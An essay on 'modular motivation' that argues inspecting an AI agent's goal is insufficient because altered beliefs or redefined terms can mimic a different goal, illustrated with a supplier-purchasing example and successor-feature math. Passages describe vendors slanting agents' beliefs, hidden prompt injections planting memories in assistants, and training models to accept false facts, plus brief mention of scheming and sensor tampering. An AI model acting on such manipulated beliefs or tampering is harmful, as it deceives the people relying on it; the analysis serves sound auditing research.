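# Modular motivations: separating an agent's goals from its beliefs

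## Why checking an agent's goal may not be enough

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it wants and what it believes. A person, a firm and a program that buys supplies are all agents. An agent's goal, or motivation, is what it is trying to bring about, and its beliefs are what it takes to be true, with more or less confidence. An agent has a modular motivation if its goal is in a separate part that someone could find, read and replace without changing the agent's beliefs or skills. Such a part would be useful to people who appoint an agent to act for them, because they could agree on a goal, install it, and check later that it is still there.

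An agent's behavior depends on its beliefs as well as its goal. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a pizza-delivery drone with a harmless goal. The drone's map labels a highway as the delivery address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. Inspecting only the drone's goal would not have revealed the error in its map.

### Goals, beliefs and expected utility

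*Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, uses travel insurance to illustrate the standard way decision theory combines wants and beliefs. The insurance costs $10, and a traveller who needs it gets a $500 refund. If the traveller puts the chance of needing it at 1%, the insurance is worth 1% × $500 = $5 on average, and buying it is a mistake. A traveller who put the chance at 3% would value it at $15 and buy it. The two travellers care equally about money and choose differently only because their beliefs differ.

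In general, an agent does not know which of several states of the world holds. It gives each state *s* a probability P(*s*), and these probabilities express its beliefs. Its goal takes the form of a utility function, a rule that gives a number u(*a*, *s*) to the outcome of taking action *a* in state *s*, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities:

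EU(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s*) · u(*a*, *s*)

The agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which tests whether the beliefs that language models report match their choices, uses the same formula, with beliefs and preferences as its two components. The agent's policy is the full rule for what it does in each situation. Its world model is the part or aspect of the agent that represents how the world is and how the world responds to actions. The drone's map is part of its world model.

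Part of the reason to expect real agents to fit this scheme is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine restates. The theorem applies to an agent that can compare any two gambles and whose preferences never run in a circle. It also requires that small changes in probability never reverse the agent's preferences abruptly, and that mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't change how the agent ranks them. Such an agent chooses as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. Few agents meet these conditions exactly. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, by Bradley, reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who devised a method for measuring belief and desire together, thought the theory "cannot be made adequate to all the facts" but called it a useful approximation. An approximation is enough here, because the argument needs only that conduct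 depends on beliefs as well as on goals.

### Two suppliers

A firm tells a purchasing agent to minimise cost. Supplier A charges 100 and always delivers. Supplier B charges 80, but when B fails to deliver, the firm loses a further 100. B really fails 5% of the time. Counting utility as cost with a minus sign, the agent compares:

EU(A) = −100

EU(B) = 0.95 × (−80) + 0.05 × (−180) = −85

So the agent should buy from B, at an expected cost of 85. Now suppose the agent believes that B fails 30% of the time. It then expects B to cost 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 180 = 110, so it buys from A, which seems cheaper by 10. It is still trying to minimise cost. It would make the same choice if it believed that B's failure rate was anything above 20%.

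A different agent knows the true rate but has a hidden preference for A, strong enough to offset a cost of 25. It therefore treats A's cost as 75 and B's as 85, so it also picks A by a margin of 10.

| Agent | Believed failure rate of B | Hidden bonus for A | What A counts as | What B counts as | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed, wants low cost | 5% | 0 | 100 | 85 | B, by 15 |
| Misinformed, wants low cost | 30% | 0 | 100 | 110 | A, by 10 |
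| Well informed, favours A | 5% | 25 | 75 | 85 | A, by 10 |

In both of the last two cases, the firm loses an expected 15 per order. Checking the goal would catch the agent that favours A but not the misinformed one.

Changing the prices would not distinguish the two agents either. If A raised its price or B cut its price, both agents would stay with A until the change exceeded 10, then switch to B. Changing the cost of a failed delivery would distinguish them. If that cost were 40 instead of 100, the misinformed agent would put B's expected cost at 92 and buy from B, while the agent that favours A would put B at 82 and stay with A, which it puts at 75. But an auditor would have to know to vary that cost. Experience may not correct the false belief either, because an agent that never orders from B never sees B deliver.

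### How the beliefs come to be slanted

Suppose the agent comes from a vendor that profits when A gets the order, and the vendor has promised an agent whose only goal is to minimize the customer's cost. The vendor can keep this promise and still favor A by slanting the delivery records the agent learns from, or by choosing, from several agents with the agreed goal, one that already distrusts B. If the customer finds out, the vendor also has a better excuse than if it had changed the goal, because an estimate of 30% could be an honest mistake, while a secret bonus of 25 for one supplier is hard to explain innocently.

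Outsiders with a similar interest already try something similar. Microsoft (2026) describes companies that hide instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a user clicks the button, the companies want the user's AI assistant to save the instruction in its memory. Microsoft found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Some are instructions to remember the company as a trusted source, an attempt to plant a belief without changing the assistant's task. Others are instructions to recommend the company first, which is closer to a plain order.

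A developer can also train a model to treat false statements in its prompt as its own knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) did this with a small language model in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*. When tested on statements that were not in its training, the model answered simple questions as if the false statement were true, without citing the prompt, 86% of the time, up from 9%. Its scores on three tests of general ability stayed within noise, so a customer who tested only for ability would not have noticed the change. However, the model abandoned these beliefs more easily when challenged than beliefs trained in one at a time.

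The same result can occur without anyone intending it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest real counterpart to the purchasing agent, an experiment in which AI models shopped in a mock online store with randomly shuffled product positions. The three models studied most closely, all from 2025, favoured the top row of the page. The estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 would pick the upper of two otherwise identical listings about 3.4 times as often as the lower. Telling a model to ignore position made no significant difference. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top row, and this change does not appear to have been deliberate.

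It is unclear whether this slant comes from the agent's goals or its beliefs. Allouah and colleagues fit a statistical model in which position adds to a product's utility, as if the agent liked the top row. But an agent that believed stores put their better products at the top would make the same choices.

Unintended slants can also enter through training text. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which tested how deeply language models take up planted facts, found that documents explicitly labelled as false still changed the models' beliefs, though the label weakened the effect for the most outlandish claims. A developer could therefore leave discredited reports in the training data, labelled as false, and still shift the agent's beliefs.

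Checking an agent's goal may not be enough even when nobody has made a mistake. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two parties with different beliefs and utility functions who build one machine to act for both. He derives that, for no other policy to serve one party better without serving the other worse, the machine must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. Even if the parties agree on the machine's goal, that doesn't settle whose beliefs it should use. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, an essay on AI systems that act for different parties, notes that many priors (the probabilities an agent holds before it sees the evidence) may be reasonable, and lists agreement on a common prior among the possible remedies.

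### The argument

Put in general terms, where G is the goal that the parties agreed on:

1. An agent's goals and beliefs jointly fix its conduct.
2. For many other goals G′, some altered beliefs would make an agent with goal G act as an agent with goal G′ would.
3. So finding G in an agent does not show that it will act as a well-informed holder of G would.

Conclusion: anyone who wants to know how the agent will act must check its beliefs as well as its goal.

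Goals and beliefs don't completely determine what an agent does, because agents also differ in skill and some choose partly at random. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes desires, beliefs and actions as a triad in which knowing two often allows a reasonable guess at the third. This looser connection is enough for the argument, because it means that a change of belief can change what an agent does while its goal stays the same. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) provides some direct evidence of this in language models. Teaching a model that it was worthless, instead of worthy, lowered the share of cases in which it voiced a need of its own by roughly 7 to 15 points. However, a belief in one's own worthlessness may well also change what one wants, so a belief about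 a supplier's delivery record would make a cleaner test.

The second premise is about "many" goals, not all. *Utility vs Probability*, an online essay on steering an AI system through its utility function, shows that a change in utilities can match a change in probabilities. A reply to the essay shows that the reverse fails in general. If two goals lead to different actions in a state to which the agent gives any weight, no change in how likely it thinks that state is will make the two policies agree everywhere. In the supplier example, suppose B can prove, before the order goes out, that it will deliver this time. The cost-minimiser then buys from B at 80, whatever it thinks of B's general record, and the agent that favours A still buys from A at 75. So slanted beliefs cannot fully imitate every goal. The premise still holds because a customer can rarely observe the agent in every such situation.

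The step to the third line assumes without argument that an agent might really have the altered beliefs. An opponent could object that a capable agent cannot stay badly wrong for long. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that supports this objection. If an agent does nearly as well as possible by a known goal across a large family of changes to its environment, it must have a nearly accurate causal model of whatever bears on that goal. Competence therefore does limit how slanted an agent's beliefs can be. But a customer can use the theorem only with evidence that the agent performs well under all those changes, and a customer who has tested the agent's conduct that thoroughly hardly needs to inspect its goal.

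Even when an agent's beliefs fit everything observed so far, its behaviour in a new situation may still be unpredictable. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments and has learned precisely how each works out in the patients it sees. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two causal models agree exactly on the existing data but differ about these new patients. Under the first, treatment 1 succeeds 80% of the time and treatment 0 only 20%. Under the second, treatment 0 succeeds 80% of the time and treatment 1 only 40%. The system's goal is the same either way, and an observer who has only the existing data cannot tell which treatment it will choose. A check of the agent's beliefs therefore has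 to cover what it expects in situations it has not yet met, which is much harder than looking for errors in its records.

### Three separate questions

Whether anyone could carry out such a check depends on three easily confused things: whether an agent's goal can be a distinct part of it, so that someone could change the goal and nothing else; whether an observer can infer the goal from the agent's behavior; and whether someone who distrusts the agent or its supplier can verify the goal.

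The answers can differ for the same agent. If a single line of code sets the purchasing program's objective, its goal is about as distinct as a part can be. But a customer who sees only the orders cannot infer that objective, because the misinformed agent and the agent that favours A place the same orders. Levine notes that in general, without further assumptions, the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a world model. Smith and colleagues encounter this problem with language models. An observer of animals can usually assume hunger or fear and infer the beliefs from there, but with a language model both the goals and the beliefs are in doubt.

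If the customer were shown the line of code, they would not need to infer the goal. They would still have to verify that this is the code that runs, that nothing else in the program overrides it, and that the 30% in the supplier file is an honest estimate.

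## What it means for a motivation to be modular

To say that an agent's goal is a separate part of it can mean four different things:

- *Location*: the goal sits in one identifiable part of the agent.
- *Replaceability*: someone can change the goal while the agent's beliefs and skills stay as they were. The swap test checks this by replacing the goal and looking for changes in anything other than what the agent pursues.
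- *Readability*: someone can tell what the goal is without working out the rest of the agent.
- *Portability*: the goal keeps its meaning when someone copies it into another agent.

An agent can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose the purchasing agent's goal is one line of code, "minimise column 4 of the supplier table". The line is easy to find and replace, but nobody can tell what it means without looking at the table. In another firm's agent, where column 4 lists delivery times, the same line means "buy from whoever delivers fastest".

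A goal can also be opaque because the agent learned it. The essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes agents that learn from rewards (reinforcement learning) and store their learned desires in a separate data structure. A developer could know where that structure is in memory and still be unable to interpret its contents.

### Orthogonality, Hume and separate beliefs

Writers on AI often treat goals and intelligence as independent, which resembles modularity but is a weaker claim. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named this the orthogonality thesis: more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning one the agent pursues for its own sake. Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, considers the thesis false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long,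 and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe can hardly act on it. He defends a narrower version, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal that isn't too complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents could exist. It leaves open whether anyone could change an existing agent's goal. There might be one brilliant agent that wants to cure diseases and another that wants to make paperclips, with no way to turn either into the other except by starting again. Modularity does imply a good deal of orthogonality, because an intelligent agent whose goal can be replaced with any other shows that many combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Armstrong uses this reasoning to say that the thesis is trivially true for agents whose programmers give them a utility function,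 since the programmers could substitute another. He then sets the case aside, because neural networks, genetic algorithms and humans don't have clear and separate utility functions.

One of his designs for the harder cases has a replaceable goal only at the level of the whole system. A simple monitor threatens a capable agent that cares above all about its own survival, and punishes it when it fails to advance some goal G. Changing G in the monitor redirects all the agent's skills, much as a gun to the head redirects a person's. The agent's own final goal is still to survive, whatever G is.

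The Humean view, after the philosopher David Hume, holds that beliefs and desires are distinct kinds of mental state and that a belief alone never moves anyone to act. The view concerns what kinds of state an agent has, not where the agent stores them, so a Humean could accept that a person's beliefs and desires depend on all the same neurons. A program with a separate slot for its goal does not prove Hume right about people, because a designer can build into a machine a separation that evolution never built into a brain. Armstrong notes that Bostrom thought even the orthogonality thesis could hold without the Humean theory.

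Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, use a similar term, "propositional modularity", for a third idea, which they find in everyday talk about minds. People assume that beliefs and desires are separate states, that each has a meaning, and that each can cause behaviour. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and either desire would take her to the office. People assume that there is a fact about which one took her there today.

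Ramsey and colleagues argue that some connectionist models, which are networks of simple units joined by links of varying strength, have no such separate states. In these models, information about any one proposition is spread over many units and links, each of which carries information about many propositions. They don't claim that the best account of human memory will turn out to be a network of this sort, but they conclude that if it does, beliefs as common sense understands them don't exist.

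Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects that a state can be spread over a whole network and still have effects. So even if no separate part of the network represents a proposition, it doesn't follow that the representation of that proposition causes nothing. She compares such a state to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics even though the chemical structures that make it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. She also cites a very simple network, by Forster and Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is distributed across the network.

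Egan's reply seems right about causes, and judging by the network she cites, a goal can probably be replaced even if it isn't stored in one place. Her reply is less useful to someone who wants to inspect an agent, because she allows that it may not be clear how to change one particular proposition in such a network. Even if experts could in principle replace a goal by adjusting thousands of links together, that wouldn't help a customer who can't find out which links are involved.

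Modular motivation is also coarser than propositional modularity. It requires a boundary between the goal and the beliefs, but not between individual beliefs. A network with no separate beliefs could still receive its goal through a separate input. Conversely, an agent might store each attitude as a separate sentence and still lack modular motivation, because one sentence might be "B is a rogue", which mixes an estimate of B's conduct with a dislike of B.

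### Designs with a slot for the goal

The simplest agent with a goal slot is a model-based planner. It uses its world model to predict the outcome of each available action, scores those outcomes with a reward function, and takes the action with the best score. A well-informed purchasing agent built this way buys from supplier B if its reward function counts money. If the firm replaces that reward function with one that counts only failed deliveries, the agent uses the same predictions but buys from supplier A. The planner passes the swap test as long as its world model predicts whatever the new goal concerns. It couldn't score actions by their carbon emissions, for example, if its world model didn't track emissions.

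Someone has to supply the reward function for an agent in a complex environment. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that such an agent will have to learn its world model, so the model will consist of many unlabelled items, and the agent's desires will have to refer to those items somehow. One way is to let the agent learn its desires too. The essay describes a simple process inside the agent that compares each reward with what the agent expected and adjusts the agent's desires to shrink the difference. The process works without any understanding of the world, so it assigns credit to whatever the agent happened to be thinking about. Over time, this produces complicated desires that may contradict one another.

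The essay also suggests a design, modelled on the brain, that would keep the agent's goal easy to understand. The agent learns a few dozen forecasts, such as how likely a plan is to end in eating a lot of food, and a simple rule turns them into a score. The rule adds points for food when the agent is hungry and subtracts them when it is full. Most of the complexity is in the forecasts, and the rule stays short enough to read.

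#### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise version of this split. They describe each step of an agent's life by a list of features φ, and assume that the reward for a step is a weighted sum of its features:

r(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = φ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · w

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the action and *s*′ the situation that follows. The weights w express the goal, and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up the results". The value of an action is the total reward that the agent expects if it takes the action and then follows its policy π, with a factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because every reward uses the same w, one can take w outside the sum:

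Q^π(*s*, *a*) = E^π[φₜ₊₁ + γφₜ₊₂ + γ²φₜ₊₃ + …] · w = ψ^π(*s*, *a*) · w

The successor features ψ are the agent's expected totals for each feature. To give the agent a new goal, one replaces w and multiplies it by ψ again. Barreto and colleagues suggest, among other uses, applying this to a producer whose production line stays much the same while the prices of its goods, represented by w, vary.

For a single order, let the features be money paid and failed deliveries. The cost-minimising firm's weights are −1 and −100. For A, ψ is (100, 0), and for B it is (80, 0.05), so the values are −100 and −85, as before. A hospital that loses 1,000 from a failed delivery would change the second weight to −1,000. B's value would then drop to −130, and the agent would buy from A without learning anything new. The misinformed agent from the previous section has the firm's weights, but its ψ for B is (80,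 0.3). Its mistake is in ψ, so inspecting w alone would not reveal it.

ψ also includes what the agent expects *itself* to do later. Suppose the firm is choosing between two contracts for the next two months. Under the fixed contract it pays 100 each month and every delivery arrives. Under the flexible contract it pays 90 for a certain delivery this month. Next month it can choose a saver delivery, which costs 60 and fails 30% of the time, or an express delivery, which costs 95 and never fails. Leaving out the discount factor, the totals are:

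| Contract | Choice next month | Money paid | Expected failures | Value if a failure costs 100 | Value if a failure costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | none | 200 | 0 | −200 | −200 |
| Flexible | saver | 150 | 0.3 | −180 | −450 |
| Flexible | express | 185 | 0 | −185 | −185 |

An agent trained for the firm learns to take the flexible contract and then the saver delivery, so its ψ for the flexible contract is (150, 0.3). Given the hospital's weights, it values the flexible contract at −450 and the fixed one at −200, and signs the fixed one. But the best plan for the hospital is the flexible contract followed by an express delivery, at −185. The agent misses this plan because its ψ is still based on the expectation that next month it will choose as the firm would. It loses 15 because of this false belief about its own future behavior, even though it has the right goal and a true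 picture of both contracts.

The paper *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) attributes the problem to the fact that the order in which rewards arrive depends on both how the environment works and the current policy. Barreto and colleagues address this by keeping the successor features of several policies. For each action, the agent calculates the value under every policy in its library and uses the highest. If it had once learned to choose express deliveries, it would now find the value of −185 and sign the flexible contract. Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as every policy in the library, apart from a shortfall of at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in the agent's estimates of their values. They don't prove that it is the best policy for the new goal, and an agent that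 had never learned to choose express deliveries would still sign the fixed contract.

The swap test therefore needs an exception for the agent's beliefs about its own future behaviour, which should change when its goal does. If the swap left those beliefs unchanged, the agent would have false expectations about what it will do.

Successor features let an agent switch goals but not environments, because they assume that the tasks share the same dynamics and differ only in their rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates this assumption, and *Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (2018), which separates dynamics from reward in its own way, makes the same point. If B's failure rate changes, the agent has to learn ψ again.

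The other limit is that w, the goal slot, can also contain beliefs. Barreto and colleagues mention that a weight could indicate how available a feature is as well as how desirable. If an agent puts a low weight on supplier rebates, its owner may not care about rebates, or suppliers may seldom pay them. A reader can't tell which from the number alone.

#### A fixed goal and a written goal

AI researcher Yann LeCun has proposed an architecture in which the goal has a known location and nobody is supposed to change it. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a cost module computes a single number that measures the agent's discomfort. Part of the module, the intrinsic cost, is hard-wired by its designers and measures immediate discomfort, such as damage. The rest, a critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. In slides for a talk, LeCun (2022)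 adds that this trainable part is configurable and implements subgoals.

The essay *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes LeCun's reason for fixing the intrinsic cost, which is to keep the agent's behaviour from collapsing or drifting towards something bad. He rules out changes from outside as well as changes through learning. The goal therefore can't be replaced, which is a reasonable trade for stability if the designers got it right the first time. A fixed intrinsic cost doesn't protect the agent from false beliefs, because the critic's output is a forecast. If the critic wrongly learned to predict trouble from every order placed with B, the agent would avoid B even though its intrinsic cost hadn't changed.

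Language agents look more promising on all four counts. A language agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and keeps its goals, plans and observations as text. Its goal is a sentence in a file, so an operator can overwrite it, anyone who knows the language can read it, and it still makes sense in another agent's file.

A sentence in a file does nothing until a program acts on it, and the program may not use it in the way its words suggest. Suppose an agent's code reverses the meaning of each goal when saving it and reverses it again when retrieving it. The file then contains "do not buy from B" while the agent sets out to buy from B. A defender of language agents can reply that the stored words don't need their ordinary meaning, as long as someone who knows the program can translate them.

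That reply handles this case, where the translation takes a few lines of code. It is weaker where the translation happens inside the language model. Training then determines what the model treats as a cost when instructed to "minimise cost", and how far that instruction outweighs the model's other tendencies. The shopping models that Allouah and colleagues tested kept favouring certain positions on the page when instructed to ignore position. A written goal is one influence on a language agent's choices, and reading it doesn't reveal how strong the others are.

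### What the words of a goal refer to

Portability is the hardest of the four properties to achieve, because a goal refers to things in the world through a world model. "Minimise cost" means something to an agent only if its model has an entry for cost. An agent that never exchanges goals with another still faces this problem when its own model changes.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the set of things that an agent's model recognises its ontology. He imagines an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers specified through the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in its model at all. Its goal now refers to something that its model no longer contains. The agent has to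 resolve this "ontological crisis" before it can plan anything.

de Blanc works through a small example. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function gives 1 to square 4 and 0 to the others. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The old utility function says nothing about five-square corridors.

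His solution is to translate each new square into a probability distribution over the old squares and look up the old utilities. To choose the translation, he pairs it with a second one in the opposite direction and asks that each model be able to stand in for the other. One should be able to take a square in the new model, translate it into the old model, predict the effect of a move there, translate the result back, and arrive at nearly the same prediction that the new model makes. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see. A program that started from random translations and improved them step by step settled on several different answers. The best of ten runs gave this:

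| New square | Corresponding old square |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The new square 5 gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0, so the agent still heads for the right end. This goal was easy to preserve because the agent can see when it reaches the end of the corridor under either model. If the goal had been to stand on square 2, the same table would give the new square 2 a utility of 1 and the new square 3 a utility of 0.503. The agent would then treat the middle of the corridor as about half as good as its target, although the original goal gave the middle no value.

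de Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large ontologies. He also considers defining goals in terms of what the agent's sensors report, because the possible reports stay the same when the model changes. He rejects this, since the people who build agents care about the world and not about sensor readings, and an agent with such a goal might tamper with its sensors.

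Less dramatic changes happen whenever an agent learns. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* (Herd, Read and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes motivation drift, in which an agent comes to want different things, from representation drift, in which it comes to interpret the world differently, so that the same goal leads to different actions. Learning to like mushrooms is an example of motivation drift. Representation drift occurs when someone who protects pets decides that cows count as pets and starts to protect them too.

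The remedies conflict because hard-coding a goal prevents motivation drift but requires the goal's fixed terms to keep referring correctly as the agent learns. Herd and colleagues suggest that people cope because their goals can change. Someone who helps the poor out of religious duty may lose their faith but keep helping because they have come to value it for its own sake. This is a hypothesis, supported by examples but no experiments. If it is correct, the flexibility that makes human goals hard to install and check also protects them when beliefs change.

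Representation drift gives a vendor a second way to change an agent's behavior without changing the text of its goal. Suppose A's bill of 100 consists of 75 for the goods and a "partnership fee" of 25, and the agent's world model classifies partnership fees as investment instead of cost. The agent knows that it will pay A 100 in total and that B fails 5% of the time, and all its forecasts about money and deliveries are correct. But it counts A's cost as 75 and B's as 85, so it buys from A.

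This agent arrives at the same numbers as the agent with a hidden preference for A, so an auditor could not tell the two apart by changing the cost of a failed delivery or by letting B prove in advance that it will deliver. The auditor could expose the trick by having A fold the fee into its price, but would have to suspect the fee first. With the fee in the price, this agent would count A's full 100 and switch to B, while the agent with the hidden preference would stay with A.

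In the terms of Barreto and colleagues, the weights w are the ones the firm asked for, and ψ correctly forecasts the features. But φ has changed, because the feature labelled "cost" now covers less than it should. If the goal is identified with its text, the agent misunderstands an intact goal, but if it is identified with what the text refers to, the goal itself has changed. Either way, we would not find the problem by comparing the text with the agreed one, or the agent's forecasts of payments and deliveries with what happened. A check also has to include what the agent takes the goal's terms to cover.

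One could try to make a goal more robust by adding content to it. *On Goal-Models* proposes treating a goal as the same kind of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Someone who wants to build a great cathedral has an idea of how its parts should fit together, but could hardly assign a number to every possible building. A reader replying to the essay suggests that such a goal would survive an ontological crisis better, because it would contain some account of why its parts matter, which the agent could use to repair the goal if one of them turned out not to exist. The essay describes the idea as fairly undeveloped. A goal that includes its own picture of the world also takes much longer to read, and the picture may be wrong.

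### When there is no slot

In all these designs, somebody chose to give the agent a separate goal, but nobody makes that choice when training a neural network. In the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith distinguishes two ways a network could pursue goals. In clean goal-directedness, the network's processing divides into a "goal slot" and a "goal-pursuing engine" that contains the world model, the reasoning and the skills. In messy goal-directedness, the network behaves as if it had a goal because different circumstances set off a tangle of rules of thumb, impulses and desires, and it's hard to separate the goals from the beliefs or skills. Carlsmith treats the distinction as a matter of degree and says he isn't fully clear about it.

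Carlsmith places humans somewhere in the middle. Most people can reason their way through a task they have never done before, so they must have something like an engine that works for many goals. But people also find themselves taking a cookie when they walk past the jar. He expects a similar mixture in AI systems. The need to cope with many different environments favours explicit reasoning about goals, while the need to be quick and efficient in a few environments favours rules of thumb. A trader with good instincts for the bond market will often beat one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts might fail with cryptocurrencies.

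Carlsmith illustrates the consequences with two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a soft-hearted defender of animal rights who wants the wages so he can donate them to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or the money and just loves doing the work efficiently. They are equally strong and intelligent, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will handle the animals less roughly and his own horror will distract him. Bob has adopted the goal of doing the job well, yet his other values still affect how well he can do it. Carlsmith also mentions people who do keep their other values from interfering with their work, such as spies who work for governments they despise, so people seem to pass the swap test in some jobs and fail it in others.

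When a messy agent makes a choice, there may be no fact about whether its goal or its beliefs produced it. Suppose a network trained on years of purchasing decisions has learned to stay with suppliers it has used before. It may contain only that habit, with no separate estimate that new suppliers fail more often and no separate preference for familiar ones. Replacing a messy agent's goal would also take more than editing one part. Carlsmith expects that training might have to change a messy network's rules of thumb, its tastes and what it pays attention to in order to redirect it. He leaves open how clean or messy trained networks are, which is a question for experiments on their internals.

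A developer who doesn't want to rely on training to separate goals from beliefs cleanly could build an agent from components that have no goals of their own. One component describes the situation, another takes that description and a goal from the user and proposes a plan, and a third carries out the plan. A route planner works this way, since it finds a route to whatever address the user enters.

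Armstrong describes a powerful version in which an AI of merely human ability, with goal G, consults what he calls an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including questions about the consequences of actions. The lesser AI asks what each possible action would lead to and takes the one that serves G best, so the pair acts as a superintelligent agent with goal G. Armstrong uses this to argue that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must also deny that Oracles are possible. The pair's motivation is also modular, because someone could replace G in the lesser AI without changing the Oracle.

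Such a system has weaknesses where its components interact. The lesser AI and the Oracle must use the same definition of "cost". A component that proposes plans may overlook whole kinds of plan, and training it to plan well might give it aims of its own. The design also depends on the Oracle being accurate, as Armstrong's definition requires. A vendor who supplied only the Oracle could still steer orders to A by making it overstate B's failure rate, even if the customer wrote all of the part that holds the goal.

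## How a change of belief matches a change of goal

Stuart Armstrong's *Utility vs Probability* derives the change in an agent's utilities that matches a given change in its probabilities. He wanted an AI system to act as if some event were more likely than it is, without giving the system a false belief, so he looked for a change to its utility function that would have the same effect.

### Multiplying the odds or the stakes

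Take an event X that the agent cannot affect, and write ¬X for the case where X doesn't happen. The agent is comparing two actions, α and ω. Let D(X) be how much better α is than ω if X happens, and D(¬X) how much better it is if X doesn't happen. The expected advantage of α is

P(X) · D(X) + P(¬X) · D(¬X)

Now multiply the odds of X, which are the ratio of P(X) to P(¬X), by some number *k*. The new probabilities still have to add up to 1, so they are *k*P(X)/Ω and P(¬X)/Ω, where Ω = *k*P(X) + P(¬X). The expected advantage of α becomes

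[*k* · P(X) · D(X) + P(¬X) · D(¬X)] / Ω

Alternatively, leave the probabilities alone and multiply the agent's utility by *k* in every world where X happens. This multiplies D(X) by *k* and doesn't change D(¬X), so the expected advantage is

*k* · P(X) · D(X) + P(¬X) · D(¬X)

The two results differ only by the factor Ω, which is positive and the same for every pair of actions. The agent with altered beliefs and the agent with the altered goal therefore rank all their actions in the same order.

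In the supplier example, let X be the event that B would fail to deliver this order. The true odds are 5 to 95, and the misinformed agent's odds are 30 to 70, so *k* is (30/70) ÷ (5/95) = 57/7, or about 8.14. If B would fail, A is better by 80, because A costs 100 and B would cost 180. If B would deliver, A is worse by 20.

| Agent | Weight on worlds where B would fail | Weight on worlds where B would deliver | Advantage of A |
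|---|---|---|---|
| True odds, ordinary goal | 0.05 | 0.95 | 4 − 19 = −15 |
| False odds, ordinary goal | 0.30 | 0.70 | 24 − 14 = 10 |
| True odds, utility × 57/7 if B would fail | 0.407 | 0.95 | 32.57 − 19 = 13.57 |

Here Ω is 1.357, and 13.57 divided by 1.357 is 10, the misinformed agent's margin.

The third agent knows that B fails 5% of the time. Its goal is strange, because it multiplies every cost, including the 100 it pays to A, by 8.14 in worlds where B would fail. But it makes the same choices as the misinformed agent at any price and any cost of failure, and it also buys from B if B can prove in advance that it will deliver. Those two comparisons distinguished the misinformed agent from one that simply prefers A, but they would not distinguish the misinformed agent from the third agent.

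### When the agent can affect the event

The derivation assumed that P(X) is the same whatever the agent does. Suppose instead that the order has already gone to A, and that the agent can spend 10 to ensure that B would not have failed. A cost-minimiser would keep the 10, whatever it believed about B, because B isn't supplying anything. The agent with the altered goal counts A's price as 814 if B would have failed and as 100 otherwise, an average of 135.71. Spending the 10 reduces its expected total to 110, so it spends the money.

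This agent's behavior also depends on where the zero of its utility scale is. Adding 1,000 to every utility, perhaps to include the value of the goods, wouldn't change what an ordinary agent does. Buying from A would have a utility of 900 in every world. But if someone then multiplies the utilities by 57/7 in worlds where B would fail, buying from A is worth about 7,329 in those worlds and 900 in the others, so the agent would now pay to sabotage B.

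*Utility vs Probability* solves this by adding a constant to the utilities in X-worlds, chosen so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not X happens. With the order already placed with A and the original zero, the constant is 714, because −814 + 714 = −100. In general, though, the utility an agent expects if X happens is an average over everything else it is unsure about, weighted by its own probabilities. The right constant depends on those probabilities, so nobody can write down this goal without consulting the agent's beliefs.

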